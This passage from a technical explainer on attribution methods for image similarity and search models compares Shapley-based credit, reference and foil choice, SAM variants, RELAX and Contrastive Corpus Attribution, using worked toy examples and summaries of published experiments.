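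Merrick and Taly found the same pattern in real data. A model of bicycle rentals predicted 210 rentals for a particular hour, against an average of 151. Time of day got an average credit of 3 rentals and temperature got 47, yet time of day had the largest effect, positive or negative, in over 60% of the individual comparisons. In a model of income, education had an average credit of −0.01. After they sorted the comparisons into five clusters, its credit was +0.08 in one cluster, with 28% of the references, and −0.47 in another, with 2%.

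They recommend checking the spread of the individual credits before relying on the average, and clustering the credits if the spread is wide. A small sample can also make the average imprecise. With 100 random references, the credit for time of day was −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15.

A narrower background set can give a more useful answer than a broad one. Merrick and Taly's loan model gave a rejected applicant with a high income a risk score of 0.28. Credit score, income and debt burden each received an attribution of 0.00 relative to all applications, but 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03 relative to accepted applications only, almost a third of the total attribution. How to choose a group of examples for similarity models is covered in a later section.

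### What the Shapley axioms leave open

None of these disagreements violates a Shapley axiom. In the guitar example, the regions of $y$ get the following credits, depending on which picture fills the gaps:

| Reference for $y$ | Guitar region | Person region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Guitar alone | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Person alone | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Each row is the only division that satisfies the axioms for its own value function, so the axioms give no reason to prefer one row to another.

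Merrick and Taly make the point with a model that recommends an applicant to a moving company only if he is male and good at lifting. Both conditions are equally necessary, and the applicant meets both. Four methods, all based on Shapley values, nevertheless gave the following credits:

| How the method fills gaps | Male | Good lifter |
|---|---|---|
| With values that fit the known features | 0.028 | 0.472 |
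| From applicants in the data | 0.050 | 0.450 |
| From the data, one feature at a time | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| With all values equally likely | 0.375 | 0.375 |

Merrick and Taly consider the unequal credits counterintuitive, but these credits can be defended. In the data, 90% of applicants are male but only half are good lifters, so being a good lifter distinguishes this applicant more than being male does. The equal credits describe the rule itself better. Someone auditing the company for discrimination should prefer them, because the unequal credits make the condition on sex look almost irrelevant.

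Treating all values as equally likely also has a drawback, because it can produce references that don't resemble the data. In the income model, nearly every reference drawn this way had capital gains, although the person being explained and over 90% of the people in the data had none. So the explanation put almost all the credit, −0.79, on capital gains.

### Unrealistic mixtures

To compute a Shapley value, we have to score mixtures of the input and the reference. With 20 parts there are over a million combinations, and only the input and the reference themselves are sure to be realistic. Another combination might put a guitarist's torso from one picture in front of a kitchen from the other. The model wasn't trained on such pictures, so the credits partly depend on how it scores unrealistic inputs. Integrated gradients has a similar problem, because halfway along its path the input is an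 even blend of the two pictures.

Choosing filler that fits the remaining parts makes the mixtures more realistic, but it can credit features the model ignores. Merrick and Taly also tried a version of the hiring model that uses only whether the applicant is male. Every good lifter in the data was male, so an applicant who could lift had to be male. Filler that respected this link credited sex and lifting with 0.05 each, while filler chosen independently credited sex with 0.10 and lifting with 0. The unrealistic mixtures gave the better answer in this case for a user who wants to know what the model responds to.

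Another way is to start from a reference already close to the input, so that the mixtures change little. This is one reason to use comparable cases and nearby counterfactuals. Geiger and colleagues take this approach furthest by generating a healthy version of each patient's image. They require that a medical reference be a plausible image, that it be close to the original, and that the classifier detect no sign of the disease in it.

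They tested this with integrated gradients on esophageal pressure recordings, chest X-rays and brain scans, and measured how much of the credit fell outside the region marked as diseased:

| Reference | Pressure recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blurred input | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Average healthy image | 81% | 91% | 83% |
| Random healthy image | 83% | 94% | 75% |
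| Generated healthy version (best variant) | 72% | 85% | 60% |

The generated references performed best on all three, though they only narrowly beat blurring on the X-rays. The healthy images of other people did much worse, which suggests that a reference should resemble the input as well as be realistic.

Integrated gradients gives zero credit wherever the input equals the reference, so a generator that edits only the diseased region would guarantee a good result on this test, whatever the classifier does. Geiger and colleagues' generator also edited other areas. When they used the plain difference between the original and the healthy version as the heat map, between 87% and 97% of it fell outside the marked region. The classifier's gradients therefore contributed a good deal to the result. Whether the maps describe the classifier correctly is harder to say, because a classifier may also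 use evidence outside the region that people have marked.

In the guitar example, $b$ is this kind of reference, because it is $y$ without the person. It is plausible and close to $y$, but it fails the third requirement because it scores 4 instead of 0. This is an advantage for a comparison, since someone who asks why $y$ scored higher than $b$ doesn't want the first 4 points explained.

### When nobody names the foil

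People often ask "why this result?" without saying what they are comparing it with. In a well-known story, the bank robber Willie Sutton was asked why he robbed banks and said "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all.

Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, tested how people guess the missing foil. About 50 participants read 15 short scenarios, such as one in which Sally opens a window, and chose which of three alternatives someone had in mind when asking why. Three other groups of about the same size read the same scenarios and answered a different question about the alternatives. The share of people who chose each alternative as the foil correlated with the other groups' choices as follows:

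| Question to the other group | Correlation with choice of foil |
|---|---|
| What could happen next? (asked before they learned the outcome) | 0.58 |
| What is closest to what happened? | 0.62 |
| What could have happened instead? | 0.82 |

People seem to look more for what the questioner might have expected, given what they now know about the outcome, than for what is similar to the actual event.

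If the same holds for search, the runner-up, though closest in score, may often be the wrong guess at what the user has in mind. A user who asks why a picture came first may be comparing it with one they expected to see but that ranked fortieth. This is only a suggestion, because the experiment was about people's actions in a handful of written scenarios and offered participants a fixed set of foils.

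Relying on a chatbot to guess the foil doesn't look reliable either. Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B picked the most common human answer in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10, while two much smaller models did so in 6 and 5. The models' choices of foil also weren't consistently related to their judgments of what could have happened instead. Besch and Gerstenberg conclude that chatbot users may have to state the foil. A search page could make this easy by letting users click on the result they had expected.

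## Shapley credit for the parts of one input

Suppose the user has clicked on the picture they expected to see, which makes that picture the foil $b$. The simplest explanation of why $y$ scored higher gives each part of $y$ a single credit. For this we can use the value function of Hamilton and colleagues from earlier, with the foil filling the gaps:

$$v(S) = s\bigl(x, \mathrm{mask}_b(y,S)\bigr).$$

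Here $\mathrm{mask}_b(y,S)$ keeps the parts of $y$ that are in $S$ and takes all the others from $b$, so the Shapley values add up to the lead of $y$ over $b$. (Readers of the original paper should know that its text describes the mask as replacing the parts in $S$ and calls the score a distance. Either change alone would reverse the sign of every credit, but the paper's formulas fit the version given here.)

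The parts can be superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours. This choice adapts LIME and Kernel SHAP, two popular methods for explaining classifiers, to search. The parts can also be locations in the encoder's last feature map, for which there is sometimes an exact formula for the credit.

### A formula for averaged features

Suppose the encoder averages its last feature map over all locations, $H$ rows by $W$ columns, and the score is a dot product. Write $\bar x_c$ for the average of channel $c$ in the query, and $y_{c,p}$ and $b_{c,p}$ for the values of that channel at location $p$ in the result and the foil. Then

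$$v(S) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_c \bar x_c \Bigl(\sum_{p \in S} y_{c,p} + \sum_{p \notin S} b_{c,p}\Bigr).$$

Adding location $p$ to $S$ replaces $b_{c,p}$ with $y_{c,p}$ and leaves everything else alone. The score therefore changes by the same amount whichever locations are already in $S$. The Shapley value is the average of these changes over all orders, and since they are all equal, it is simply

$$\phi_p = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_c \bar x_c\,(y_{c,p} - b_{c,p}).$$

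Summing over the locations turns $y_{c,p}$ and $b_{c,p}$ back into averages, which confirms that nothing is missing:

$$\sum_p \phi_p = \sum_c \bar x_c\,(\bar y_c - \bar b_c) = s(x,y) - s(x,b).$$

Hamilton and colleagues call the result a Search Activation Map (SAM), after the class activation map, an older heat map for classifiers. A class activation map weights each channel by what the classifier has learned about a label, while SAM takes its weights from the query's embedding.

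Zhu, Yang and Chen (2019), in *Visual Explanation for Deep Metric Learning*, had already derived a map of this kind without $b$, but they ran into a problem with the bias, a constant vector that the final layer of many networks adds to every embedding. The result's bias affects its score but belongs to no location, so it has no place on a heat map of the result. Comparing with $b$ removes this problem because $y$ and $b$ have the same bias, which cancels.

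The guitar search from the first section used SAM, and its map moved from the guitar to the player when the second-best result served as $b$. In the toy version, the query's embedding is (2, 1) and there are two locations, so the formula gives:

| Reference | Guitar region of $y$ | Person region of $y$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | ½ (2×4 + 1×0) = 4 | ½ (2×0 + 1×2) = 1 | 5 |
| $b$ | ½ (2×0 + 1×0) = 0 | ½ (2×0 + 1×2) = 1 | 1 |
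| $b$ with its guitar in the second region | ½ (2×4 + 1×0) = 4 | ½ (2×(−4) + 1×2) = −3 | 1 |

The real guitar search provides only one pair of heat maps, chosen as an illustration. When Hamilton and colleagues measured how good their explanations were, they used blurred images or plain average colours as references, not competing results. So we don't know how often SAM picks out the right region when the reference is a runner-up.

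### Matching the regions of two pictures

The last row of the table is the alignment problem mentioned earlier. Checking the sum won't reveal the mistake, because the total is correct wherever the guitar is in the foil.

One could rearrange the foil before using it. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (2019) does this for classifiers. It looks for cells in one picture's feature map that change the predicted label when copied into another's, and any cell may replace any other. To find the best single edit, it tries all pairs of cells (2,401 for a 7-by-7 grid) and keeps the one that most increases the probability of the new label.

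Choosing matches by their effect can pair regions that don't correspond. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) points out that the method may replace a bird's wing with another bird's head, and also requires the two regions to be semantically consistent. A similar mismatch would occur in the guitar example. When the foil has its guitar in the second region, the copy that raises its score most puts the guitar from $y$ into the empty region. This raises the score by 4 but gives a picture with two guitars, as in the last row of the table.

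So the match has to depend on what the regions contain. Pairing regions whose feature vectors are most similar would match guitar with guitar and recover the credits of 0 and 1. In real pictures, some regions may still have no sensible match.

Filling every gap with the foil's average feature vector makes the credits independent of where the guitar is, but they are still wrong. Each credit becomes its average over all possible ways of matching the regions. In the example, the credits are 0 and 1 for one match and 4 and −3 for the other, so the averages are 2 and −1.

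### Dividing the lead among the parts of the query

We can avoid matching $y$ with $b$ by leaving both whole and asking which parts of the query favour $y$. Let $a$ be the picture that fills the gaps in $x$. The value function is now a difference between two scores:

$$w(S) = s\bigl(\mathrm{mask}_a(x,S),\,y\bigr) - s\bigl(\mathrm{mask}_a(x,S),\,b\bigr).$$

For averaged features and a dot product, the same argument as before gives

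$$\psi_p = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_c (x_{c,p} - a_{c,p})(\bar y_c - \bar b_c).$$

Only the averages of $y$ and $b$ appear, so the position of the guitar in the foil doesn't affect the credit. In the example, $\bar y - \bar b$ is (0, 1). With zero as the masking value, the guitar region of the query gets ½ (4×0 + 0×1) = 0 and the person region gets ½ (0×0 + 2×1) = 1. The two results needn't be the same size, or even the same kind of input as the query. If someone types a query and gets pictures, this design divides the lead among the words of the query.

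The drawback is that the foil no longer fills the gaps, so we have to choose a masking value for the query as well. The credits add up to the interaction from the previous section, which equals the lead only if the model finds $a$ equally similar to both results. It may well find a black picture more similar to one of them. If $a$ is the picture of the person alone, both regions of the query get 0 credit.

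Researchers in face recognition have used this design. A face-matching system takes a photograph, called the probe, and returns a list of candidates, and an examiner may want to know why the top candidate came ahead of the second. Williford, May and Byrne (2020), in *Explainable Face Recognition*, explain such choices with three pictures: the probe, a mate (another picture of the same person) and a nonmate (a picture of someone else), which serves as the foil. The area around the eyes and nose dominates the similarity of almost any two faces, so a heat map without a foil would highlight that area for nearly everyone, much as the toy example without a foil highlights the guitar.

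One of their methods, DISE, covers small patches of the probe while keeping the mate and nonmate fixed, and measures how much this reduces the mate's lead over the nonmate. DISE uses squared distances, but for embeddings of length one, the squared distance is 2 minus twice the cosine, so the difference between the two squared distances is twice the lead. Williford and colleagues tried filling the patches with grey and with a blurred copy of the probe, and blurring did better on their benchmark. The masking value therefore affected the results even though the foil was always the same.

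DISE covers only two small patches at a time, so it measures what a region adds when nearly all of the face is visible, which is not the region's Shapley value. If three regions of a face would each be enough for a match, covering two of them may change very little and give none of the three much credit. The Shapley value would divide the credit among them, because it also counts the cases where the other regions are missing.

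*Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) argues against explaining three pictures with one map. Williford and colleagues want to highlight the regions that are most similar to the mate and least similar to the nonmate, but these may not be the same regions. The paper proposes separate maps for the mate pair and the nonmate pair, and also explains why the mate pair matches better.

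This is a fair objection to looking for regions that are extreme in both respects, but it doesn't apply to dividing the lead. By the linearity axiom, a region's credit for the lead is its credit for the score with $y$ minus its credit for the score with $b$. In the example, the query's regions get 4 and 1 for $y$, and 4 and 0 for $b$, so their credits for the lead are 0 and 1. Showing all three maps lets a user see that the guitar contributed a lot to both scores but nothing to the lead.

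### Triplet attention maps

Zheng and others had tried a rougher version of this idea before either of these papers on faces. Zheng, Karanam and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Similarity Attention*, start from an anchor, a positive example that should be close to it and a negative example that should be further away. These correspond to $x$, $y$ and $b$. They first give each dimension of the embedding a weight,

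$$w_c = \bigl(1 - |e_{x,c} - e_{y,c}|\bigr)\;|e_{x,c} - e_{b,c}|,$$

which is large if the anchor agrees with the positive example on that dimension but differs from the negative one. They then multiply each picture's embedding by these weights, add up the results and use Grad-CAM to make a heat map of the total. Each of the three pictures gets its own map. In one of their examples, the maps highlight the face of the cat in the anchor and in the positive picture, and the face and ears of the dog in the negative one.

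In the guitar example, the embeddings are (2, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 0), so the weights are 0 for guitar and 1 for person. The map of $y$ then gives 0 to the guitar region and 1 to the person region. This is correct and holds wherever the guitar is in the foil, because the weights depend only on the embeddings.

But the credits don't generally add up to the lead. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) presents a later version of the method in which all embeddings have length one. The weights in the example then become about 0.11 and 0.45, and the weighted total for $y$ is 0.29, although $y$ leads $b$ by only 0.11. Some of the 0.29 comes from the guitar. Like Grad-CAM, the method can also credit regions that have no effect, and it drops negative values, so it can't show that a region counted against $y$. Triplet attention is a reasonable first guide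 to where to look, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributed.

### What changes under cosine

The formula for SAM requires each location to add the same amount whatever else is in the picture. Cosine similarity does not meet this condition because it divides by the length of the embedding, which depends on all the locations together.

An easy workaround is to calculate the lengths once, from the complete pictures, and treat them as constants. Zhu and colleagues do this, as does *Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (Stylianou, Souvenir and Pless, 2019). Both methods' maps add up exactly to the cosine, so Stylianou and colleagues could also rank a collection by the credit of one region of the query, for instance to find landmarks with similar archways.

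In the guitar example, the product of the two lengths is 5, so the guitar and person regions of $y$ get 4/5 and 1/5. These credits add up to the cosine of 1, but they don't match how much the cosine drops when we blank out each region, which is 0.55 for the guitar and 0.11 for the person. With $b$ as the reference, the credits are 0 and 0.2. Their total is almost twice the actual lead of 0.11, because the embedding of $b$ is shorter than that of $y$. Hamilton and colleagues likewise found that SAM's credits missed the required total by about half a point on average when their search engines used cosine.

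Under cosine, a foil can also score lower than $y$ because it contains something extra. Suppose the foil has the same guitar and person as $y$, plus a dog next to the person. Its second region has the value 4 in a third channel for dogs, so its embedding is (2, 1, 2). The query has no dog, so the foil would tie with $y$ under the dot product. But the dog makes the foil's embedding longer and turns it away from the query, so its cosine score is 0.25 lower than that of $y$.

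If we divide this lead among the parts of the query, with the query's length held fixed, the guitar gets 0.20 and the person gets 0.05, even though both are the same in the two results. The lead is actually due to the foil's dog, which can't get any credit because it isn't in the query. If we instead divide the lead among the parts of $y$, with $b$ as the filler, the guitar region gets 0 and the region where the foil has its dog gets 0.25. Neither design is better in every case, since crediting the query avoids the alignment problem but crediting the result can locate a fault in the foil.

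Max pooling, which keeps each channel's largest value instead of its average, causes a similar difficulty. Stylianou and colleagues credit only the location with the largest value, except in a tie. If a channel has the values 4 and 3.9 at two locations, the first gets all the credit, although removing it would lower the maximum by only 0.1. The Shapley values relative to zero are 2.05 and 1.95.

For more complicated networks, Zhu and colleagues replace the nonlinear steps with linear approximations around the actual input. Hamilton and colleagues point out that this amounts to computing the Shapley values of the approximation. The approximation may be accurate for small changes to $y$, but a foil can be far from $y$.

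### Sampling instead of a formula

Without a formula, we have to estimate the Shapley values by scoring mixtures of $y$ and $b$. Hamilton and colleagues use Kernel SHAP, which turns this into a regression. The method draws random subsets $S$ of the parts, builds the mixture for each subset and records its score. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which parts the mixture keeps:

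$$v(S) \approx \phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i .$$

The fitted $\phi_i$ are estimates of the Shapley values, provided that each subset has the weight

$$\frac{|N|-1}{\binom{|N|}{|S|}\,|S|\,(|N|-|S|)} .$$

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set because the denominator is zero. In practice, the fit must match $s(x,b)$ and $s(x,y)$ exactly, which is how the method satisfies the efficiency axiom. With these weights, the best linear fit over all subsets gives the exact Shapley values even if the true scores aren't linear in the parts. Sampling the subsets instead of using all of them only adds noise.

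Hamilton and colleagues divided pictures into about 50 superpixels and, for each explanation, scored 5,000 of the roughly $10^{15}$ possible mixtures. The encoder has to process each of these mixtures from the beginning. The researchers also applied the same regression to locations in the feature map, a version they call Kernel SAM. Kernel SAM needs less compute per mixture, because the encoder processes each picture only once and the method repeats only the averaging and the cosine. But the encoder mixes information between locations, so a heat map over these locations corresponds only roughly to the picture.

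Their other replacement for SAM, IG SAM, is the repaired version of Grad-CAM described earlier, here with $b$ as the reference for integrated gradients. It needs only about a hundred evaluations, but it requires the model's gradients, whereas Kernel SHAP on superpixels needs only the scores.

Under cosine, the three kinds of SAM give the guitar and person regions of $y$ the following credits:

| Method | $b$ as given | $b$ with its guitar in the second region |
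|---|---|---|
| SAM with fixed lengths | 0 and 0.20 | 0.80 and −0.60 |
| Kernel SAM | 0 and 0.11 | 0.28 and −0.17 |
| IG SAM | 0 and 0.11 | −0.03 and 0.14 |

Kernel SAM and IG SAM both correct the total, and their results match when the foil aligns with the result. When it doesn't, they differ on which region helped and which hurt, even though they explain the same score with the same reference.

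### The path from the reference to the input

The methods disagree because they take different paths from $b$ to $y$. Kernel SAM replaces whole regions, so with the misaligned foil it goes through a picture with either two guitars or none, and the picture with none has a much lower cosine. IG SAM changes both regions gradually and at the same rate. As one guitar fades out, the other fades in, so the average amount of guitar stays the same and most of the credit goes to the person.

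IG SAM doesn't solve the alignment problem. Under the dot product, it still gives 4 and −3, because the rate of change is constant along the path. Its credits look sensible under cosine because every embedding on this path points in nearly the same direction as the query's, so a little more or less guitar hardly changes the cosine.

*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) connects the two approaches. It divides each feature's change from the reference to the input into $m$ equal steps and treats every step as a player. A feature's credit is the sum of its steps' credits. With $m = 1$, this is the ordinary Shapley value, and for smooth models it approaches integrated gradients as $m$ grows.

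Their example is a function containing the product $x_1 x_2^2$, where both features go from 0 to 1. The product rises from 0 to 1, and neither feature can raise it alone. The ordinary Shapley value therefore gives each feature 1/2. If both features increase together, with $x_1 = x_2 = t$, their credits are

$$\int_0^1 t^2\,dt = \tfrac{1}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int_0^1 2t^2\,dt = \tfrac{2}{3},$$

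because the score changes twice as fast with $x_2$ as with $x_1$. With 50 steps per feature, Aumann-SHAP gives 0.333 and 0.667.

Belahcen and Mussard describe the equal split as biased and the split into thirds as the ground truth. But they get the thirds by integrating along the straight path, so calling the equal split biased assumes that this path is the right one. That is plausible for a feature such as cholesterol, which can change gradually, but less plausible for a guitar in a photograph, since a user who compares two search results isn't thinking of a half-transparent guitar. Replacing whole regions seems closer to what the user is asking, although it produces pictures with two guitars.

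The choice can matter in practice. In a heart disease model that Belahcen and Mussard studied, cholesterol and two other measurements had a joint effect of 0.0103. Cholesterol's share of it was +0.0034 with the equal split and −0.0044 with Aumann-SHAP. In a credit model, the two methods ranked the features differently for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%).

They also tested the methods on a picture of a handwritten 1 by changing its pixels to those of a 7, starting with the pixels that had the most credit. The classifier gave the 7 a probability of at least 50% after 4 pixels with Aumann-SHAP and after 5 with the ordinary Shapley value. Both methods needed 6 pixels to reach 90%. These experiments all used classifiers, so they don't show how often the path changes an explanation of similarity. The path never changes the explanation under the dot product with averaged features. Under cosine, one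 can compute both Kernel SAM and IG SAM from the same feature maps. If a region's credit changes sign between the two, that is a reason to check whether the foil lines up with the result.

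## Groups of examples as the reference

Questions about similarity often compare an input with groups of examples instead of a single foil. Someone might ask why a model places a photograph near pictures of dogs rather than cats. A classifier has a score for each label, so we could explain the difference between its scores for "dog" and "cat". An encoder trained without labels returns only an embedding, with no entry that stands for dogs. We first have to turn the embedding into a single number that measures how much more similar the photograph is to the dog pictures than to the cat pictures, and then divide that number among the parts of the photograph.

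### Similarity to the input's own embedding

The simplest such number needs no other examples. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, compare an altered copy $\tilde x$ of the input with the original $x$:

$$g_x(\tilde x) = e_x \cdot e_{\tilde x}.$$

The embedding $e_x$ stays fixed while the copy changes, so any method for classifiers can explain $g_x$.

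The idea comes from a method that explains classifiers by making a map for every label and adding up the maps, weighted by the predicted probabilities. For an embedding, the weights are its entries instead of probabilities, so entries near zero count for little. If the attribution method is linear, as the Shapley value is, the weighted sum of the maps equals a single map of $g_x$, so one calculation replaces hundreds.

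If the method also satisfies efficiency, the credits add up to the squared length of $e_x$ minus a baseline. In the guitar example, the query's squared length is 5. Relative to zero, the guitar region gets 4 and the person region gets 1. These are the same credits as in the search, because the best result was identical to the query.

With cosine similarity, a plain gradient map is blank here. The original has a cosine of 1 with itself, which is the maximum, so all the derivatives at that point are zero. Masking avoids this because it moves the copy well away from the original.

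Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, combine cosine with random masks. Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid of zeros and ones. They enlarge it smoothly to the size of the picture and multiply it with the pixels, which darkens some areas. If $M_p$ is the mask's value at pixel $p$, the importance of that pixel is

$$R_p = \mathbb{E}_M\bigl[\, s(x,\, x \odot M)\, M_p \,\bigr],$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel scores high if the embedding tends to stay close to the original when that pixel is visible.

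These scores don't add up to the similarity, and a pixel with no effect doesn't get a score of zero. If the similarity is independent of $M_p$, the formula gives the average similarity times the average of $M_p$, which can be well above zero. So only the differences between pixels' scores are informative. Wickstrøm and colleagues average over 3,000 masks and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with 99% probability. But their bound gives an error of about 0.03 for that number of masks, and would require about 26,500 masks for 0.01. The bound is a worst case, so the actual error may be smaller.

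RELAX did better than gradient maps in its own paper's tests. With SimCLR, an image encoder trained without labels, the highest-scoring pixel was on an object in 68.7% of photographs from one dataset, against 60.1% for the best gradient method. When thirteen people chose their preferred maps for ten pictures, RELAX got 79 of the 130 votes, and a variant that removes pixels with highly variable scores got another 29. *REPEAT* (2024) points out that this variability doesn't measure how certain it is that a pixel matters. A third test checked whether the important pixels affected a classifier's predictions, but the classifier was AlexNet, not one of the encoders that RELAX was explaining.

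Because RELAX has no classes, Wickstrøm and colleagues merged all the objects in a picture into one target for the first test, so a map could do well without separating a dog from a car. Explaining an input by its similarity to itself gives the same map whether the user is interested in the dog or the car, which Chris Lin and colleagues (2022) identified as one of two limits of the approach. With an outside reference, the map can change. In an example from *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025), a picture contains both a dog and a car, and the method highlights the dog when the reference is a dog and the car when the reference is a car.

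The other limit is that self-similarity doesn't distinguish between directions of movement away from the input. Removing the person from $x$ in the guitar example makes the picture more like a guitar alone and leaves an embedding of (2, 0), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the original. Fading the guitar from 4 to 1.5 makes the picture more like a portrait and gives (0.75, 1), but the cosine is also 0.89.

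### Contrastive Corpus Attribution

Lin and colleagues' alternative, Contrastive Corpus Attribution (COCOA), uses two groups of examples. The corpus $C$ shows what the user is asking about, such as dogs, and the foil set $F$ shows the alternative, such as cats. The number to explain is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil set:

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} s(\tilde x, c) \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} s(\tilde x, f).$$

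With the dot product, $e_{\tilde x}$ is a factor in every term, so we can take it out of both sums:

$$\gamma(\tilde x) = e_{\tilde x} \cdot d, \qquad d = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} e_c \;-\; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} e_f .$$

The contrastive direction $d$ points from the average of the foil set to the average of the corpus. The same proof works for cosine similarity if we first divide every embedding by its length.

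So the two groups affect the explanation only through $d$, which we can compute once and reuse. After that, scoring an altered picture takes one run of the encoder and one dot product, however many examples the groups contain.

To get credits, we use $\gamma$ as the score in any method that explains a single number. For Shapley values, the value function is

$$v(S) = \gamma\bigl(\mathrm{mask}_a(x,S)\bigr),$$

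and the credits add up to $\gamma(x) - \gamma(a)$. The picture $a$ that fills the gaps is still a separate choice. The foil set doesn't cancel out of these credits, as the constant $s(x,b)$ did earlier, because its similarity to the altered picture changes with every mask.

If the corpus contains only $y$ and the foil set only $b$, COCOA's value function is the one from the previous section that divides the lead of $y$ over $b$ among the parts of the query. COCOA therefore has the same main advantage, which is that nobody has to match the regions of the explained picture with those of the examples.

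If the corpus consists of guitar players like $y$ and the foil set consists of guitars like $b$, then $d$ is (0, 1), and the guitar and person regions of $x$ again get 0 and 1 relative to zero. Unlike self-similarity, this direction also distinguishes removing the person, which lowers $\gamma$ from 1 to 0, from fading the guitar, which leaves it at 1.

### How Lin and colleagues tested it

Lin and colleagues used three combinations of pictures and encoders. They paired ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with SimCLR; CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, with SimSiam, another encoder trained without labels; and MURA, a collection of bone X-rays, with a ResNet, a standard image network. The insertion test adds parts of a picture in order of credit and tracks how quickly a score rises, while the deletion test removes them in the same order and tracks how quickly it falls.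 In some tests the explained pictures came from the same class as the corpus, and in others they came from different classes. Lin and colleagues conclude that COCOA identifies the features that matter for similarity to the corpus.

The test is weaker evidence of COCOA's advantage if it tracks $\gamma$ itself, because COCOA explains exactly that score while RELAX and label-free importance explain a different one. A classifier trained on labelled embeddings gives a more independent score.

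COCOA also adds little when the input is a typical member of the corpus, because the input's embedding then points in nearly the same direction as the corpus average. In the guitar example the two are identical, so COCOA gives 4 and 1, the same as label-free importance, unless it uses a foil set.

For an input outside the corpus's class, the methods' results can differ much more. For example, with a third channel added for dogs, a picture of a person with a dog might have regions (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 4) and embedding (0, 1, 2). Explaining the picture's similarity to itself gives 1 to the person and 4 to the dog. To explain why the picture is like guitar players rather than guitars, COCOA gives 1 to the person and 0 to the dog.

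Lin and colleagues also tried COCOA on two practical tasks. In the first, they used it to explain what altered copies of the same picture still have in common according to SimCLR, an encoder trained to give such copies similar embeddings. In the second, they used CLIP, which allows the corpus to be text, and located objects in pictures by explaining each picture's similarity to text, without training the model to find objects. A map that highlights the right object is useful for locating it, but that is weaker evidence that the map is faithful, since an encoder may also recognize a boat by the water around it.

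### Choosing the groups

The examples in the foil set should share the features that the user wants to treat as given. If we compare dogs with random photographs, fur, eyes and four legs can all help explain the similarity, because most photographs don't have them. If we compare dogs with cats, these features largely cancel, and the explanation rests on features that distinguish dogs from cats, such as the shape of the muzzle. Random photographs suit a user who wants to know why the model treats a picture as dog-like at all.

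The groups may also differ in unintended ways. If most of the dogs are on grass and most of the cats are on sofas, $d$ partly points from sofas to grass, and the explanation attributes part of the similarity to any grass in the explained picture. This correctly explains the similarity to those groups, but the user was asking about the animals. The user can remove this difference by adding dogs on sofas and cats on grass until the backgrounds balance.

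It also helps to look at the two average similarities separately before explaining their difference. A picture of a car may be slightly closer to the dogs than to the cats while resembling neither. Dividing that small difference among the parts of the car would wrongly suggest that the car resembles the dogs.

A larger group makes the averages more precise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, says that for cosines between −1 and 1 the average over $n$ random foils is within

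$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}$$

of the true average with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Lin and colleagues varied the foil set from 100 to 5,000 examples. At 95% confidence, the bound is 0.27 for 100 and 0.04 for 5,000. Actual errors are usually much smaller because the cosines rarely cover the whole range. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the standard error is 0.01 with 100 foils and 0.0014 with 5,000, so a few hundred may be enough unless the lead itself is tiny.

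The corpus is often the less reliable group, since a user may have only a handful of examples. In a corpus of five, one odd picture makes up a fifth of the average. A simple check is to split the group at random, compute a map with each half and see whether the two maps agree. If all the examples show dogs on grass, though, adding more like them won't remove the grass's effect on the map.

### Mixed groups

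An average can also misrepresent a group whose members differ from one another. Suppose half the pictures in a corpus show a guitar alone, with embedding (2, 0), and half show a person alone, with embedding (0, 2). Their average is (1, 1), which looks like a picture of a guitar player, although the corpus contains none. Leaving out the foil set for simplicity, the regions of $x$ get these credits:

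| Corpus | Guitar region of $x$ | Person region of $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Guitars alone | 4 | 0 |
| People alone | 0 | 2 |
| Both together | 2 | 1 |

The last row is the average of the other two, just as Shapley credits relative to a background set are averages over its members. A user who sees only the last map may think $x$ resembles the corpus because it combines a guitar with a person.

Opposite differences can cancel here too. Suppose half the corpus shows guitars alone, (2, 0), half shows guitars with a very prominent player, (2, 2), and the foil set shows ordinary guitar players, (2, 1). Both averages are (2, 1), so $d$ is zero and every part of every picture gets zero credit, even though no picture in the corpus looks like the foils.

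One warning sign is a short $d$. Its squared length is

$$\|d\|^2 = \bar s_{CC} + \bar s_{FF} - 2\,\bar s_{CF},$$

where $\bar s_{CC}$ and $\bar s_{FF}$ are the average similarities within each group (counting each example's similarity to itself) and $\bar s_{CF}$ is the average similarity between the groups. In the last example all three are 5, so examples are no more similar within the groups than across them. This can mean that the encoder doesn't distinguish the two groups, or that at least one of them is mixed.

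A group can still be mixed when $d$ is long, and splitting it into random halves won't show this, because both halves contain the same mixture. A more reliable check is to cluster the embeddings of each group and make a separate map for each cluster. If the method works by masking, this takes little extra computation, because the encoder has already processed the masked pictures. Each new map needs only new dot products with the stored embeddings and another round of the final calculation. If the maps differ, the user should see them separately or ask a narrower question.

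### Using labels to find the direction

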